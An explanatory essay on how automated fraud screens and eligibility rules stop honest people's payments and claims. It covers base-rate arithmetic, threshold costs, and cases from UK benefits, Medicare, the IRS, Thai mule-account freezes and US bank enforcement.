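# Automated fraud blocks and insurance claim denials that follow the rules and still cause harm

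## How an automated system stops a payment or a claim

Automated payment controls are software that checks a payment or a claim against stored records and stops it when a check fails. Banks use them to block transfers that look like theft. Tax agencies and benefit offices use them to suspend money going to people who may no longer qualify, and health insurers use them to refuse bills for care. Some of this software follows a few fixed rules, such as "stop the allowance if income exceeds the limit". Some of it contains a machine-learning model, a formula that a computer has fitted to past cases to estimate how likely a new case is to be fraudulent. Either kind can cause harm even when it works exactly as its owners specified.

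### Why payers screen

*Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026), a report by the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), estimates that the department overpaid £9.9 billion in the financial year ending 2026, or 3.2% of the £308.6 billion it spent on benefits. A specialist team checks a sample of claims, and the department scales up the results. Fraud accounted for 2.2 percentage points, claimants' honest mistakes for 0.6 and officials' mistakes for 0.4. The fraud figure includes cases where the checkers only suspected dishonest intent. The department also underpaid people by an estimated 0.4% of spending.

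DWP recovers only some of the money it overpays, and £8.6 billion was still missing after recoveries. This is the practical argument for stopping a doubtful payment before it goes out. The overpayment rate also varies by benefit. DWP puts it at 8.5% for Universal Credit, which depends on earnings, savings and who lives in the household, and at 0.2% for the State Pension, which depends mostly on age and a contribution record. A benefit that depends on changing circumstances needs constantly updated information, and no office can interview millions of people every month, so comparing records is a cheaper alternative to interviews.

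### From the record to the refusal

Ruth, an invented tenant, receives a monthly housing allowance as long as her income stays below a limit. Before each payment, the benefit office receives a data feed, a stream of records from another organization on which a decision depends. Here the feed contains the wages that employers report to the tax agency. Software matches each wage record to a claimant by identity number, name and date of birth. A bad match can attribute a stranger's wages to Ruth.

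The system then tests the case. A fixed rule compares her wages with the limit and returns a yes or a no. A model returns a score instead, say between 0 and 1, and somebody has to pick the threshold above which the system acts. A lower threshold catches more fraud but also flags more honest tenants.

If Ruth's case fails the test, the system flags it, marking it for a check or a stop. The office decides separately how to respond to the flag. It may send the case to a caseworker and keep paying. It may place a hold, a temporary stop on a payment or account while a question is open (offices also call this a suspension, and banks call it a freeze). Or it may issue a denial, a decision not to pay or approve the claim. If Ruth was eligible all along, her flag was a false positive. A screen's precision is the share of flagged cases that are actually fraudulent or ineligible. If a screen flags 100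 tenants and 40 are ineligible, its precision is 40%, and the other 60 are false positives.

A letter then goes out asking Ruth for payslips by a certain date. If she replies, somebody checks the payslips and releases the money. If the office receives no reply, a default applies, and the hold commonly becomes a procedural denial, which is a refusal for a missing form, document or reply, without a finding that the person is ineligible. The letter may have gone to her old flat, but the software records only that nothing arrived by the date.

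An insurance claim takes much the same route. Private contractors process claims for Medicare, the US federal health insurance for older and disabled people. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, sets out their procedure in its *Medicare Program Integrity Manual* (2024). Suppose a doctor bills for a vitamin B12 injection. The claim arrives with the patient's Medicare number, the doctor's provider number, the date, and codes for the diagnosis and the procedure. The contractor runs it through "edits", pieces of coded logic that automatically pay all or part of a claim, automatically deny it, or suspend it for review by a trained clinician or claims analyst. One type of edit checks whether the diagnosis fits the procedure. For a B12 injection, which is CMS's own example, a fitting diagnosis would be pernicious anemia or the loss of the stomach or the last part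 of the small intestine. Other edits count how often a patient has had a service within a period, or check whether doctors in that specialty normally bill for it.

When the contractor suspends the claim, it may ask the doctor for the medical records. CMS tells contractors that they should not extend the deadline in a review before payment, and that they must deny the claim if the records do not arrive in time. If the doctor does not reply, the contractor attaches two standard codes to the denial, one meaning that the payer does not consider the service a "medical necessity" and one meaning that the patient's record is missing. The denial therefore carries a reason that sounds medical, although nobody assessed the patient's condition. If the records arrive after the denial, generally within 15 days, the contractor may reopen the claim but does not have to.

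CMS says claims are filtered this way because there are too many to review each one. Contractors use screening tools to find the claims most likely to contain improper billing, but they may not deny a claim merely because it fails one criterion in such a tool. A reviewer has to make an individual determination. An edit, however, may still deny a claim without a reviewer.

Insurers also run checks before treatment. Prior authorization is an insurer's approval, which the patient or doctor must get before treatment for the insurer to cover it. A denial at that stage, including one based on medical-necessity software, can stop the treatment as well as the payment. After any denial, the claimant can usually appeal. The overturn rate is the share of appealed denials that the payer or an outside body reverses, in full or in part. Some systems also have an exception path, a defined way to take a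 case off the automatic route so that a person can decide it differently. In Ruth's office, that could be as simple as a button that lets a caseworker keep her rent payments going while the employer sorts out its figures.

### When information is missing

When information is missing, such as when the wage feed does not arrive one month, a fail-closed system stops the payment and a fail-open system lets it through. If engineers don't choose between the two, the result will depend on how some programmer handled a blank field.

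Lawyers call this sort of default a presumption. In *Rules and the Rule of Law*, the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer (1991) takes its general form from Edna Ullmann-Margalit: given one fact, a decision-maker proceeds as if a second were true until there is sufficient reason to believe otherwise. When no information arrives, fail-closed software applies a presumption that the person is ineligible, while fail-open software applies a presumption that nothing has changed since last month. Both are guesses, and they differ in who bears the loss until the question is settled. An office that overpays Ruth can try to deduct the money later, but if it withholds her payment and she loses her tenancy, she cannot recover it as easily.

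The same claims system can approve by default at one stage and deny by default at another. Medicare can pay a claim without anyone seeing the medical record if no edit (an automated check) catches it. But if an edit suspends the claim and the contractor requests the record, the claim is denied if the record does not arrive.

### Four failures behind the same letter

A person who gets a letter about a stopped payment usually cannot tell which of the following happened, although each needs a different fix.

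- The model scores wrongly. A father pays six deposits in one afternoon to caterers and florists for a wedding. His bank's model has learned that a run of payments to new recipients often means a stolen password. It gives him 0.94, and the bank freezes his account. The bank needs a better model or a higher threshold.
- The data are wrong or absent. Ruth's employer files her March wages twice, her income appears to double, and the allowance stops. Somebody has to correct the record.
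- The rule is unlawful. The office stops the allowance of every tenant under 25, a condition that appears nowhere in the statute. The records are right and the software works. Only a change of rule helps, if necessary by order of a court.
- The rule is lawful and correctly applied, but it reaches someone outside its purpose. The statute ends the allowance after eight weeks away from home, so that the office does not go on paying people who have moved out. Ruth spends nine weeks in hospital, and her allowance ends. Better data about the length of her absence would change nothing, since the length is correct.

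The last example is the clearest case of rule-compliant harm, which is harm from a decision that correctly applies the written rule to the data held, but to a person the rule was not meant to reach. The definition also covers much of the second group, because the data held may be wrong. Software that stops Ruth's allowance over doubled wages has correctly applied the income limit to the figure it held. Wrong scores are harder to classify. If the bank's written rule is "freeze any account scoring above 0.9", then freezing the father's account complied with it, though he is plainly not the thief the rule was meant to stop.

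Real cases often combine these problems. A gap in the data does the most damage when the default is to stop the payment, as happened to Northern Ireland residents in the Child Benefit checks that the National Audit Office examined in *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026). An unlawful rule may also go undetected for years because people blame the individual errors on bad data.

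### Why every general rule catches the wrong people

A more careful legislator could have written an exception for hospital stays, but other cases would still have been missed, such as a tenant caring for a dying parent in another city. In Book 5 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle argued that all law is universal, but that some things can't be covered correctly by a universal statement. The legislator writes what holds for the most part, knowing that it will sometimes be wrong. Aristotle attributed the error to the nature of practical affairs, not to the law or its author. His remedy was equity, by which whoever meets an unforeseen case should decide it as the legislator would have if he had been present. He compared this to the lead ruler used by builders on Lesbos, which bent to the shape of the stone.

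Schauer worked out the modern version in *Playing by the Rules* (1991). On his account, a rule is a generalization that stands in for a purpose. "No dogs allowed" is meant to keep a restaurant peaceful. It is over-inclusive because it shuts out a well-behaved guide dog, and under-inclusive because it does not cover bears and pigs. A minimum driving age of sixteen bars some responsible fifteen-year-olds and admits some reckless adults. Even a rule that seems to fit its purpose perfectly may fail in circumstances its drafters did not imagine.

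A rule differs from a rule of thumb in that people follow it even where doing so defeats its purpose, which Schauer calls entrenchment. If a restaurant lets its waiter admit or refuse each animal based on whether it will bother the diners, it has a goal and a useful hint, but no rule about dogs. Having rules therefore involves some over-inclusion, meaning that a rule covers cases its purpose does not. DeCew notes in her review of Schauer's book that he does not count this as a defect in the rule. A counterexample raises the question of whether to keep the rule or revise it.

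Software applies a rule more rigidly than most officials do. Schauer thinks that American judges mostly treat legal rules as strong presumptions. They take a quick "peek" at the surrounding facts and depart from the rule if they find a strong enough reason. A clerk ending Ruth's allowance might notice the hospital's address on her letter. A program can check only the fields its designers gave it, so it can't make Aristotle's correction unless somebody builds an exception path.

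Rules that a computer learns from data have the same problem. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (Cen and Raghavan, 2022) points out that the usual training methods minimize average error, and that the usual measures of success, such as accuracy and precision, are also averages. A model can do well on average and badly for a particular person, and a varied population will always include such people. The paper gives several causes. Some cases are too rare in the training data for the model to learn, and some patterns are too complicated for the type of model used. The model may also be applied to a population unlike the one it was trained on. In other cases the data lack the deciding fact, so the model treats two different kinds of people as the same. Ruth's nine weeks away look the same in the data whether she moved out or was in hospital.

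Repeating the same mistake adds to the harm. Different recruiters make different mistakes, so an applicant whom one employer overlooks may appeal to the next, but a popular hiring algorithm can reject the same applicant at every employer that uses it. Cen and Raghavan conclude that the more harm a decision can do, the harder the decision-maker should look for a possible exception before applying the rule, and that the person affected should not first have to prove that the rule was wrong in their case.

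### The case for rules

Case-by-case judgment also harms people, because an official who may set a rule aside whenever the result looks unjust will sometimes misjudge what is unjust. Schauer therefore compares whole procedures. In his hypothetical example, strict rule-following produces six mistakes in a thousand decisions and free judgment produces ten. The strict procedure is then better, even though each of its six victims can point to an obviously absurd result.

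Schauer's other main argument is that rules divide power between those who may change the terms of a decision and those who may only apply them. A police officer convinced that an unauthorized wiretap would do good still has no authority to change the law on wiretaps, and many people would want that restriction even if the officer were right. The same constraint helps prevent favoritism in a benefit office, since a clerk who dislikes Ruth cannot set her income limit below her neighbor's. Schauer thinks people often overstate the value of predictability, but consistency clearly matters to those who write rules. Mandatory minimum sentences in the US, for example, arose partly from a wish to make sentencing fairer and more uniform. Speed and cost are also reasons to use rules, since reviewing every claim individually would take more staff than any payer has, and delays harm people waiting for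 money.

The six-against-ten comparison is weak because it treats all mistakes as equally bad. Schauer acknowledges this in a footnote, where he multiplies the frequency of errors by their harm. Suppose that, per thousand tenants, the strict rule wrongly stops six tenants' rent payments, costing each tenant £2,000 in arrears, fees and a forced move, while lenient caseworkers wrongly pay ten ineligible tenants £500 each. The rule makes fewer errors but does £12,000 of damage, compared with £5,000 for the caseworkers. If the amounts were reversed, the rule would do much less damage than the caseworkers. An argument for strict automation therefore needs an estimate of what a wrongful stop costs the person whose payment is stopped, and the payer's accounts will not normally contain one.

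Courts have sometimes required individual consideration because the potential harm was severe. In *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976), which Cen and Raghavan use as their example, the US Supreme Court rejected mandatory sentences in capital cases and required consideration of the individual offender, although mandatory minimums remained in use for other crimes. When less is at stake, the law allows broader rules, such as a landlord's ban on all pets, including harmless ones. The harm from a stopped payment lies somewhere between these two cases, and its severity depends a good deal on whether the money was a tax refund or next week's rent.

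## Why fraud screens stop honest people

Even when a fraud screen works well, most of the people it stops can be honest, because honest payments vastly outnumber fraudulent ones. The base rate is the share of cases that are fraudulent before any screening.

### The base-rate arithmetic

Suppose a bank handles 1,000,000 payments in a month, of which 0.2% are fraudulent. Its screen flags 90% of the fraudulent payments and 1% of the honest ones, and the bank blocks every flagged payment.

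| | Stopped | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 1,800 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Honest | 9,980 | 988,020 | 998,000 |
| Total | 11,780 | 988,220 | 1,000,000 |

The screen's precision is 1,800 out of 11,780, or about 15%. For every fraud it stops, the bank also stops five or six honest payments. In general, if b is the base rate, c the share of frauds caught and f the share of honest cases flagged:

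precision = (b × c) / (b × c + (1 − b) × f)

When the fraud rate b is tiny, the false-flag rate f affects precision far more than the catch rate c does. If the bank's screen caught every fraud, precision would rise only to about 17%. To reach 50%, the bank would have to cut false flags from 1% of honest payments to 0.18%. Overall accuracy is a poor guide because the screen classifies 98.98% of payments correctly, while letting every payment through would classify about 99.8% correctly.

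Precision also depends on how common fraud is among the payments the bank screens. If 2% of payments were fraudulent, the same screen would have a precision of about 65%, and if 0.02% were, it would be under 2%. So a vendor's figure from a high-fraud business is little help in predicting how precise the screen will be on ordinary salary and rent payments.

### Where to put the threshold

Whether a precision of 15% is too low depends on how the harm from stopping an honest person compares with the harm from missing a fraud, a comparison Schauer left to a footnote.

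Let p be the probability that a particular payment is fraudulent, L the loss if the bank lets a fraud through, and H the harm if it stops an honest payment. Letting the payment through has an expected cost of p × L. Stopping it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × H. Stopping is the cheaper choice when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × H, which rearranges to:

p > H / (H + L)

Suppose a fraudulent payment causes a £500 loss and stopping an honest one causes £50 of harm. The bank should then stop a payment when the probability of fraud exceeds 50/550, or about 9%. At that threshold there are ten honest payments for every fraud, so stopping them all causes £500 of harm and prevents a £500 loss. If the bank counts only its own handling cost, say £5 for a phone call and a few minutes of a clerk's time, the threshold falls to 5/505, or about 1%, and the bank will stop up to a hundred honest payments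 to catch one fraud. Each of those honest customers bears the other £45 of harm, which the bank hasn't counted.

A screen can pass the 9% test overall and still stop many payments that it should let through. The screen in the table passes, since it prevents £900,000 of losses and does £499,000 of harm. But suppose that 8,000 of the 11,780 stopped payments had fairly low scores, and that only 240 of them (3%) were fraudulent. Stopping those 8,000 prevents £120,000 of losses and does £388,000 of harm to 7,760 honest customers, so the bank ought to let them through. However, the 7,760 false positives cost the bank itself only £38,800, so it gains £81,200 by stopping the payments and has no financial reason to raise the threshold.

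The rule depends on accurate inputs. A model's score of 0.94 need not mean that 94% of payments with that score are fraudulent, and the bank can't easily check, because it often never finds out whether a blocked payment was fraudulent. H is also an average over customers whose losses differ widely. If 99 customers each lose £5 worth of time and one loses £4,505 through a missed rent payment, the average loss is £50.

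To choose a sensible threshold, a payer also needs to know how fast it corrects its mistakes. If a stop costs an honest customer £10 a day, a five-day stop makes H £50 and puts the threshold at 9%. A bank that released honest payments within a day could justify stopping anything above 2%, while one that took thirty days should stop nothing below 37.5%.

### Identity-theft filters at the US tax agency

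An identity thief can file a tax return under someone else's name and Social Security number and collect the refund. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had 76 filters against this in the 2025 filing season. *The IRS Continues to Improve the Detection and Prevention* (2026), an audit by the agency's watchdog, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), describes the filters as sets of criteria, with minimum dollar amounts, based on the characteristics of known and potential thefts. It also gives their error figures.

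When a filter selects a return, the IRS generally holds the refund and compares the return with other data. If the data resolve its concerns, it releases the return without contacting anyone, as it did for 955,000 selections in 2024 and 2025. Otherwise it sends a letter, and the taxpayer has to verify their identity online, by phone, in person or by mail.

The filters selected 4.4 million returns in 2024 and 3.0 million in 2025 up to late November, or 7.5 million before rounding. Of the returns selected in the 2024 processing year, 52% were legitimate, compared with 55% the year before and an average of 59% from 2018 to 2022. The auditors give no share for 2025. They also count 2.4 million legitimate returns selected in calendar year 2024, which was about 1.4% of all returns filed. (That is nearer 55% of the year's selections, probably because the audit counts some things by calendar year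 and others by processing year.)

By late December 2024 the IRS had confirmed 185,000 thefts, about 4% of that year's selections, and was still reviewing other returns. About 44% of the selected returns were neither confirmed thefts nor known to be legitimate. Some of these presumably came from thieves who ignored the letter, and others may have come from honest people who never received it or couldn't prove who they were. The filters' precision for 2024 was therefore between 4% and 48%, depending on how many of the unresolved returns were thefts.

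The cost rule can still be applied roughly. The IRS credits the filters with protecting $4.2 billion in 2024, which is $1,750 of prevented loss for each of the 2.4 million legitimate returns held up. The filters as a whole were worth running if the average honest taxpayer suffered less harm than that, which seems likely because most people eventually receive their refund. But this total doesn't show that each individual filter was worth running.

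In 2024, the IRS widened its fraud filters to cover a type of return, redacted in the published audit, that some of them had previously excluded. Selections of these returns rose from 78,000 to 263,000, and the legitimate share rose from 22% to 50%, so the number of legitimate returns selected rose from about 17,000 to about 131,000. About 62% of the additional selections were therefore legitimate, compared with the reported 50% for all selections that year. A manager deciding whether to keep the change would need the 62% figure, although part of the rise may reflect a different mix of returns that year, and the IRS was still reviewing some of them.

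The harm the filters do also depends on the length of the delay. For returns in 2023 and 2024 that needed authentication, the IRS posted them to taxpayers' accounts within 13 days on average after the taxpayers authenticated. The auditors did not measure how long taxpayers took to authenticate. TheTaxBook's *National Taxpayer Advocate Issues Mid-Year Report to Congress*, a reprint of a 2025 official release, says that the IRS typically took several months to resolve such cases. Both figures can be right because the 13 days start only after the taxpayer passes the identity check.

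Part of the trouble is reaching the IRS by phone. In the 2026 filing season, the IRS suspended 2.6 million returns for suspected identity theft, and its identity verification line received 2.4 million calls. Staff answered 459,000 of them, or 19%, according to the *National Taxpayer Advocate Objectives Report to Congress* by the Taxpayer Advocate Service, the agency's internal ombudsman. Callers who got through waited 20 minutes on average. One person may call several times before getting through, so it doesn't follow that 81% of people never reached anyone. IRS managers say most taxpayers verify their identity online, but those who call likely include many for whom the website did not work.

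Service was poor partly because the IRS chose to move staff from answering phones to working through letters and case files, as the ombudsman had recommended. The agency had also lost 27% of its workforce since before the 2025 season. In the 2026 season, about 1.1 million taxpayers received their refunds later than normal, after an average wait of about 5.5 weeks. That count includes all causes of delay, and the report does not give a separate figure for delays caused by identity-theft filters.

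The IRS can reasonably defend broad filters on the grounds that missed fraud also hurts honest people. When a thief's return gets through, the real taxpayer has to go to a victim-assistance program, where the wait is about 18 months according to TIGTA and about 20 according to the Taxpayer Advocate Service. L should include that harm as well as the government's money, and a larger L justifies a lower threshold. A better solution is to give the IRS firmer evidence than a statistical guess, such as the Identity Protection PINs it issues for taxpayers to put on their returns to prove who filed them. In an interim review of the season, TIGTA (2026) counted 6.6 million PINs issued by March 1.

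### Following stolen money in Thailand

The IRS filters estimate whether a return looks like theft. In September 2025, Thai banks instead blocked money because it had come from an account they suspected.

A mule account is a bank account that scammers use to receive stolen money and pass it on. Sections 6 and 7 of a 2025 Thai decree on technology crime require banks to temporarily halt transactions in accounts suspected of involvement with mule accounts. Wisit Wisitsora-at, the most senior official at Thailand's digital ministry, said in Nation Thailand's *DES explains money trail suspension, not account seizure* (2025) that the suspension follows the sum that left the suspicious account and does not cover the rest of the recipient's balance.

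Nok, an invented shopkeeper, sells a fridge for 9,000 baht. The buyer pays from a mule account, with money taken from a scam victim that morning. The next day the victim reports the theft. Investigators trace the money from the victim to the mule account to Nok, and her bank puts a hold on 9,000 baht in her account. The hold doesn't depend on a model's estimate, and every link in the chain is correct. Nok did receive stolen money, but she only sold a fridge, and the rule was meant to stop criminals from moving stolen money on.

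The head of the police cybercrime bureau described much the same pattern in The Phuket News' *More bank accounts may be frozen* (2025), which carries a Bangkok Post report. He said that criminals were increasingly buying goods from unsuspecting vendors and reselling them for cash, and that some vendors had colluded in fake sales. He also said that banks automatically froze accounts that suddenly received large sums from unusual sources. This is a different kind of test, based on account activity, and it can catch an honest appliance dealer whose sales suddenly rise.

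When investigators trace stolen money from account to account, the number of accounts involved grows quickly. If every account pays five others, there are 125 accounts three steps from the victim, and the owners have less to do with the crime at each step. Thai authorities still had a reason to search widely. The central bank governor, quoted in Nation Thailand's *Thai Central Bank Fights Back Against Digital Scams* (2025), said victims took more than 18 hours to realize what had happened, while the money moved on within three minutes. The police and banks had recently widened their tracing, which affected more people's accounts, according to Nation Thailand's *BOT, TCSD and banks hold urgent talks Sunday* (2025).

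Wisit maintained that accounts remained usable apart from the disputed sum, and that freezing a whole account required a formal seizure order, but Thai PBS World reported that many small retailers could not make transactions or reach their own money. The central bank said that in some cases police told a bank to freeze more than the account held, and the system showed a negative balance. This may explain how both accounts could be true. If Nok has spent most of the disputed 9,000 baht on stock and has 4,000 left, a hold on the full 9,000 puts her at minus 5,000, and she can't use any of her money even though nobody has formally frozen the account.

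A separate fault added to the confusion on September 1, when some banks failed to update their end-of-day transactions and customers saw outdated balances. More careful tracing would not have prevented this error. The banks corrected it the next day, and the central bank told them to compensate those affected. Thai PBS World lists the error as a cause of the freezes, but the central bank's fuller explanation in The Phuket News describes only a day of wrong balances.

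After a weekend of complaints, the authorities shortened the holds. Nation Thailand's *Thai Banks Pledge Urgent Action to Unblock Accounts Amid Fraudulent Transfer Crisis* (2025) reports the rules announced on September 15. Once a customer complained and checks found no link to fraud, the bank had to release the money within four hours, or one working day at most. This had previously taken three to seven days. Any hold would lapse after seven days unless police found evidence for a full seizure, and banks would notify customers on the night of the suspension. Khaosod English's *Thai Authorities Scramble to Fix Scammer Crackdown Gone Wrong* gives a target of two hours, with review sessions at 11 a.m., 3 p.m. and 7 p.m. Pattaya Mail's *Bank of Thailand speeds up account unfreezing* explains that each session takes up to two hours and release can take up to a day. Small sums and regular merchants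 got priority.

The new deadlines reduced H in the cost rule without changing who got caught. But they helped only people who knew how to complain, and the automatic release that the central bank promised for everyone else was still in development.

Officials said that most of the freezes were justified. Of just over 100 cases reviewed on September 14, they released 11, because most of the others had a direct link to the fraudulent money trail. This doesn't show that nine in ten account holders were criminals, because the tracing is designed to find direct links, and Nok has one. The central bank's assistant governor, Daranee Saeju, also told Pattaya Mail that "verification limitations" explained the low number of releases. In another count, more than 1,300 people had asked for release but only 300 had supplied the necessary information, and officials unlocked about 10% of those. The other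 thousand requests were incomplete, which doesn't show whether those account holders were involved in fraud.

The freezes also harmed people whose own accounts were untouched, so a threshold set by counting only the people it stops would leave out part of the harm. Khaosod English photographed a satay vendor and a chicken-rice shop with signs refusing bank transfers, and queues formed at cash machines. Thairath Online's *Bank of Thailand Explains Unusual Cash Withdrawals in September 2025* (2026) reports that the central bank later attributed that month's abnormal withdrawals to fear of the freezes and said that payment habits were back to normal by October.

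### What the figure of 3 million accounts counts

About 10,000 Thai accounts were frozen each week in September 2025, which officials said was not a significant increase. The widely quoted figure of 3 million is the number of accounts suspended as of July 2025, which Nation Thailand's *Bank of Thailand to limit daily transfers to 50,000 baht* (2025) reported on August 19.

The 3 million is a running total of accounts that the authorities had linked to mule activity. Nation Thailand's *1.5 million mule accounts seized in crackdown on cybercrimes* gave an earlier total of 1,572,317 accounts between November 2023 and the end of January 2025. Banks had frozen most of them on their own initiative. If both totals counted the same thing, the authorities would have added about 55,000 accounts a week between January and July. That is far above 10,000, so the later total probably uses a broader definition.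 A month after the 3 million figure, the governor gave a figure of "over 2.8 million".

A breakdown from May 2026 suggests what a broader definition might include. Thairath Online's *Crackdown on Mule Accounts* (2026) divides the total, by then 3.56 million accounts, by level of suspicion. About 829,200 accounts were frozen and under prosecution, 750,800 were under investigation, and banks had reported another 456,800. The largest group was about 1.5 million "brown" accounts, where a bank had noticed money flows linked to mule accounts. It isn't clear that banks froze all of these. Vixio's *Thailand Launches Multi-Agency Crackdown On Mule Accounts* describes the brown category, as originally set up, as a way for banks to coordinate closer monitoring.

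The August article also says that 177,000 accounts were "linked to fraudulent activities", but that number probably counts people. Vixio explains that the color categories classify people, each of whom may hold many accounts, and Thairath Online's *DE Ministry Cracks Down on Over 3.5 Million Horse Accounts* (2026) gives a similar pair of figures, 246,000 and 3.56 million. ("Horse account" is a literal translation of the Thai term for a mule account.) The figures therefore don't show that the other 2.8 million accounts were innocent, and the 3 million can't be used as a count of honest customers whose accounts banks froze. No published figure in this series measures that.

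### Whole-account freezes and US regulators

American regulators had already penalized banks for freezing whole accounts because of a crude filter. During the pandemic, Bank of America paid unemployment benefits onto prepaid cards for 12 states, and thieves emptied some of the cards. Federal law requires a bank to investigate when a cardholder reports an unauthorized withdrawal. According to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which enforces such rules, the bank replaced reasonable investigations in the autumn of 2020 with an automated filter based on a simple set of flags. If a cardholder's report triggered the filter, the bank could reject the claim and freeze the account. Someone who had reported a theft might then also lose access to the next benefit payment.

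In July 2022 the CFPB fined the bank $100 million, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency fined it $125 million. The bank also had to compensate customers. Fraud against unemployment programs was common in 2020, so the base rate was high. But H was high too, because the benefit was many cardholders' main income.

The CFPB's order against Wells Fargo followed in December 2022, as part of a $3.7 billion settlement that also covered car loans and mortgages. The bureau found that the bank had frozen more than a million accounts because an automated filter had flagged a deposit as possibly fraudulent. Customers lost access to all the money in their accounts at the bank for an average of at least two weeks. In the bureau's view, the bank could have responded without harming them. The obvious alternative was to hold only the suspicious deposit. Both banks settled without admitting or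 denying the findings.

In December 2023, the CFPB also ordered U.S. Bank to pay nearly $21 million for locking unemployed people out of prepaid benefit accounts during the pandemic. Thai policy, meanwhile, has moved towards wider freezes. Khaosod English's *DE Minister Steps Up Crackdown on Online Scammers* (2026), a sponsored article, describes a planned database that would let every bank immediately freeze a person's accounts nationwide once the authorities had identified that person as involved in fraudulent transactions. New guidelines reported by Thairath Online allow officials to revoke a listing and unlock the accounts if an investigation clears the person. Until then, someone listed by mistake would be unable to pay the rent from an account at another bank.

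### Fraud scores for home insurance claims

Insurers use similar screens on property claims. When a homeowner reports a burst pipe or a damaged roof, software can compare the claim with past ones and assign a fraud score. A low-scoring claim may be paid right away, while a high-scoring one goes to an investigator, who asks for receipts, photographs and interviews. For an honest claimant under investigation, the harm is mostly delay and paperwork, and an insurer can easily set H close to zero because it has not refused anyone.

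Two Black homeowners in Illinois, Jacqueline Huskey and Riian Wynn, sued State Farm, a large US home insurer, in federal court in December 2022. They allege that the company's automated claims processing and fraud screening subject Black policyholders to more scrutiny than white ones, in violation of the Fair Housing Act. Their complaint relies on a survey of about 800 State Farm customers in the Midwest, in which Black homeowners reported more paperwork and more contacts with the company before it paid. The plaintiffs also allege that the software uses data that act as a proxy for race.

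The survey is evidence of a difference in treatment, but it can't show the cause. Human adjusters could produce the same pattern, and so could differences in the kind or size of insurance claim. State Farm asked the court to dismiss the case, and in September 2023 the judge dismissed some of the legal claims and let another go forward. Allowing a claim to proceed at that stage means only that the allegations, if true, could amount to a violation.

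Base-rate arithmetic shows how an insurer could have such a problem without noticing it. Take two invented groups of 10,000 claimants, each with 100 fraudulent claims, and a screen that catches 80 of them in each group. If the screen flags 2% of honest claimants in one group and 4% in the other, it sends 198 honest people to investigators in the first and 396 in the second. The insurer's report would give a single precision of 21%. Only a split by group would show that precision is 29% for the first and 17% for the second, although both groups commit fraud at the same rate. Testing the allegation against State Farm would take the same kind of split, using the company's records of which claims it flagged and what its investigators found.

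## What happens when a data feed is missing, late or incomplete

An eligibility rule usually gives a yes or a no, but the fact it depends on may be true, false or unknown. Suppose Orla, a mother in Newry, Northern Ireland, flies from Belfast to Spain for a week's holiday. The cheapest flight home lands in Dublin, so she drives the rest of the way across an open land border. A government database of UK flights shows her departure but not her return. Nobody can tell from that database alone where she is. If the software counts the weeks from a departure until it finds a return, three months later it will list Orla as three months abroad, although she has been at home for all but one week.

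### How "no record" becomes "no"

Orla's return appears only if she uses a route that the data feed covers, the airline sends her details, the details are right, and the software matches them to her benefit claim. If any of these steps fails, the result is the same, and her record shows no return.

In computer science, the closed-world assumption means treating anything missing from a database as false. The term dates to Raymond Reiter's work in 1978. The assumption is sound for an airline's own seating plan, where a seat with no booking is free, but not for a border feed that covers planes and leaves out cars, since a person with no record may have crossed by car.

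Programmers can make this assumption without noticing. In SQL, the standard language for querying databases, comparing something with an empty field gives "unknown", and a query returns only the rows where its condition is true. A programmer who asks for everyone who returned within 84 days of leaving will get a list without Orla. If the office then treats everyone missing from the list as absent, it turns "unknown" into "no", though nobody wrote that rule down.

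Even an almost complete feed can cause many wrong flags. Suppose 10,000 claimants fly abroad, 100 of them emigrate, and the feed misses 1% of the other 9,900 people's returns. The software flags the 100 emigrants and the 99 people whose returns were missed, so about half its flags are wrong. Emigrants are so rare that even this small gap in the data produces about as many wrong flags as correct ones.

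### The Child Benefit pilot

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, had this problem on a large scale in 2025. It pays Child Benefit to around 6.9 million families. In 2026–27 the weekly rate is £27.05 for a first child and £17.90 for each further one. Claimants must normally live in the UK, but HMRC may hear nothing from a family between a baby's birth and the child's sixteenth birthday. According to the National Audit Office, which audits UK government spending, HMRC first estimated that payments to people who had left the country lost it £10 million to £30 million a year. That estimate covered only losses within a single year.

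To find these people, HMRC turned to the Home Office, the interior ministry, for its travel records. These come mainly from Advance Passenger Information, the details airlines and other carriers must submit before a journey. They show who intended to travel, so a passenger who cancels at the last minute or misses the plane can still appear to have left. The UK does not currently collect border-control data on people leaving, and its data on people arriving are not on the systems the Home Office uses to share data. The Home Office told HMRC that the records could be a starting point for inquiries but could not by themselves determine where somebody lived.

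In the pilot, which ran from March to December 2024, HMRC sent the Home Office the details of 200,000 randomly chosen claimants. The Home Office compared them with 12 months of airline data and sent back the details of 4,262 who appeared to have been away for 12 weeks or more. HMRC removed 79 of these for reasons such as a death or an inquiry already under way. Experienced staff then searched the payroll tax system, Pay As You Earn (PAYE), for signs of a continuing UK job and removed another 527. HMRC immediately suspended payments to the remaining 3,656 and wrote to ask them for proof of residence. It ended the claims of people who did not reply.

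HMRC judged 61% of those 3,656 claimants ineligible, compared with 50% in its other Child Benefit checks, and took this as support for suspending payments immediately. The other 1,411 families, or 39%, were eligible but went without their payments for a time, even though the pilot had a payroll check and experienced staff.

The pilot's early results looked better. Civil Service World's *HMRC dubbed ‘cavalier’ over Child Benefit fraud crackdown* reported that its 15 investigators had removed 2,600 claimants, which is about 71% of those suspended. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* reported that appeals later reversed around 14% of the ineligibility findings. That would reduce the 2,600 to about 2,240, close to the final count of 2,245.

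### Three changes before the rollout

HMRC had planned to expand the scheme with staff who had done compliance work on tax credits, but they were not available in time, so it used temporary staff. The payroll check takes some judgment, since a PAYE record may come from a pension or an international employer, and HMRC thought it too complicated for new staff to do at the start of a case. It moved the check to the end of the process, so staff would look for evidence of a job only after they had stopped the family's money.

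Operations staff, analysts and policy staff agreed on this at a workshop in May 2025. They also lengthened the form for people who had traveled to the European Economic Area (the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein) from 14 questions to 73. Some people who move there remain entitled to Child Benefit under the Brexit Withdrawal Agreement, and the pilot had shown that HMRC needed more information to identify them. HMRC did not test the longer form, and believes that most claimants in the rollout received it.

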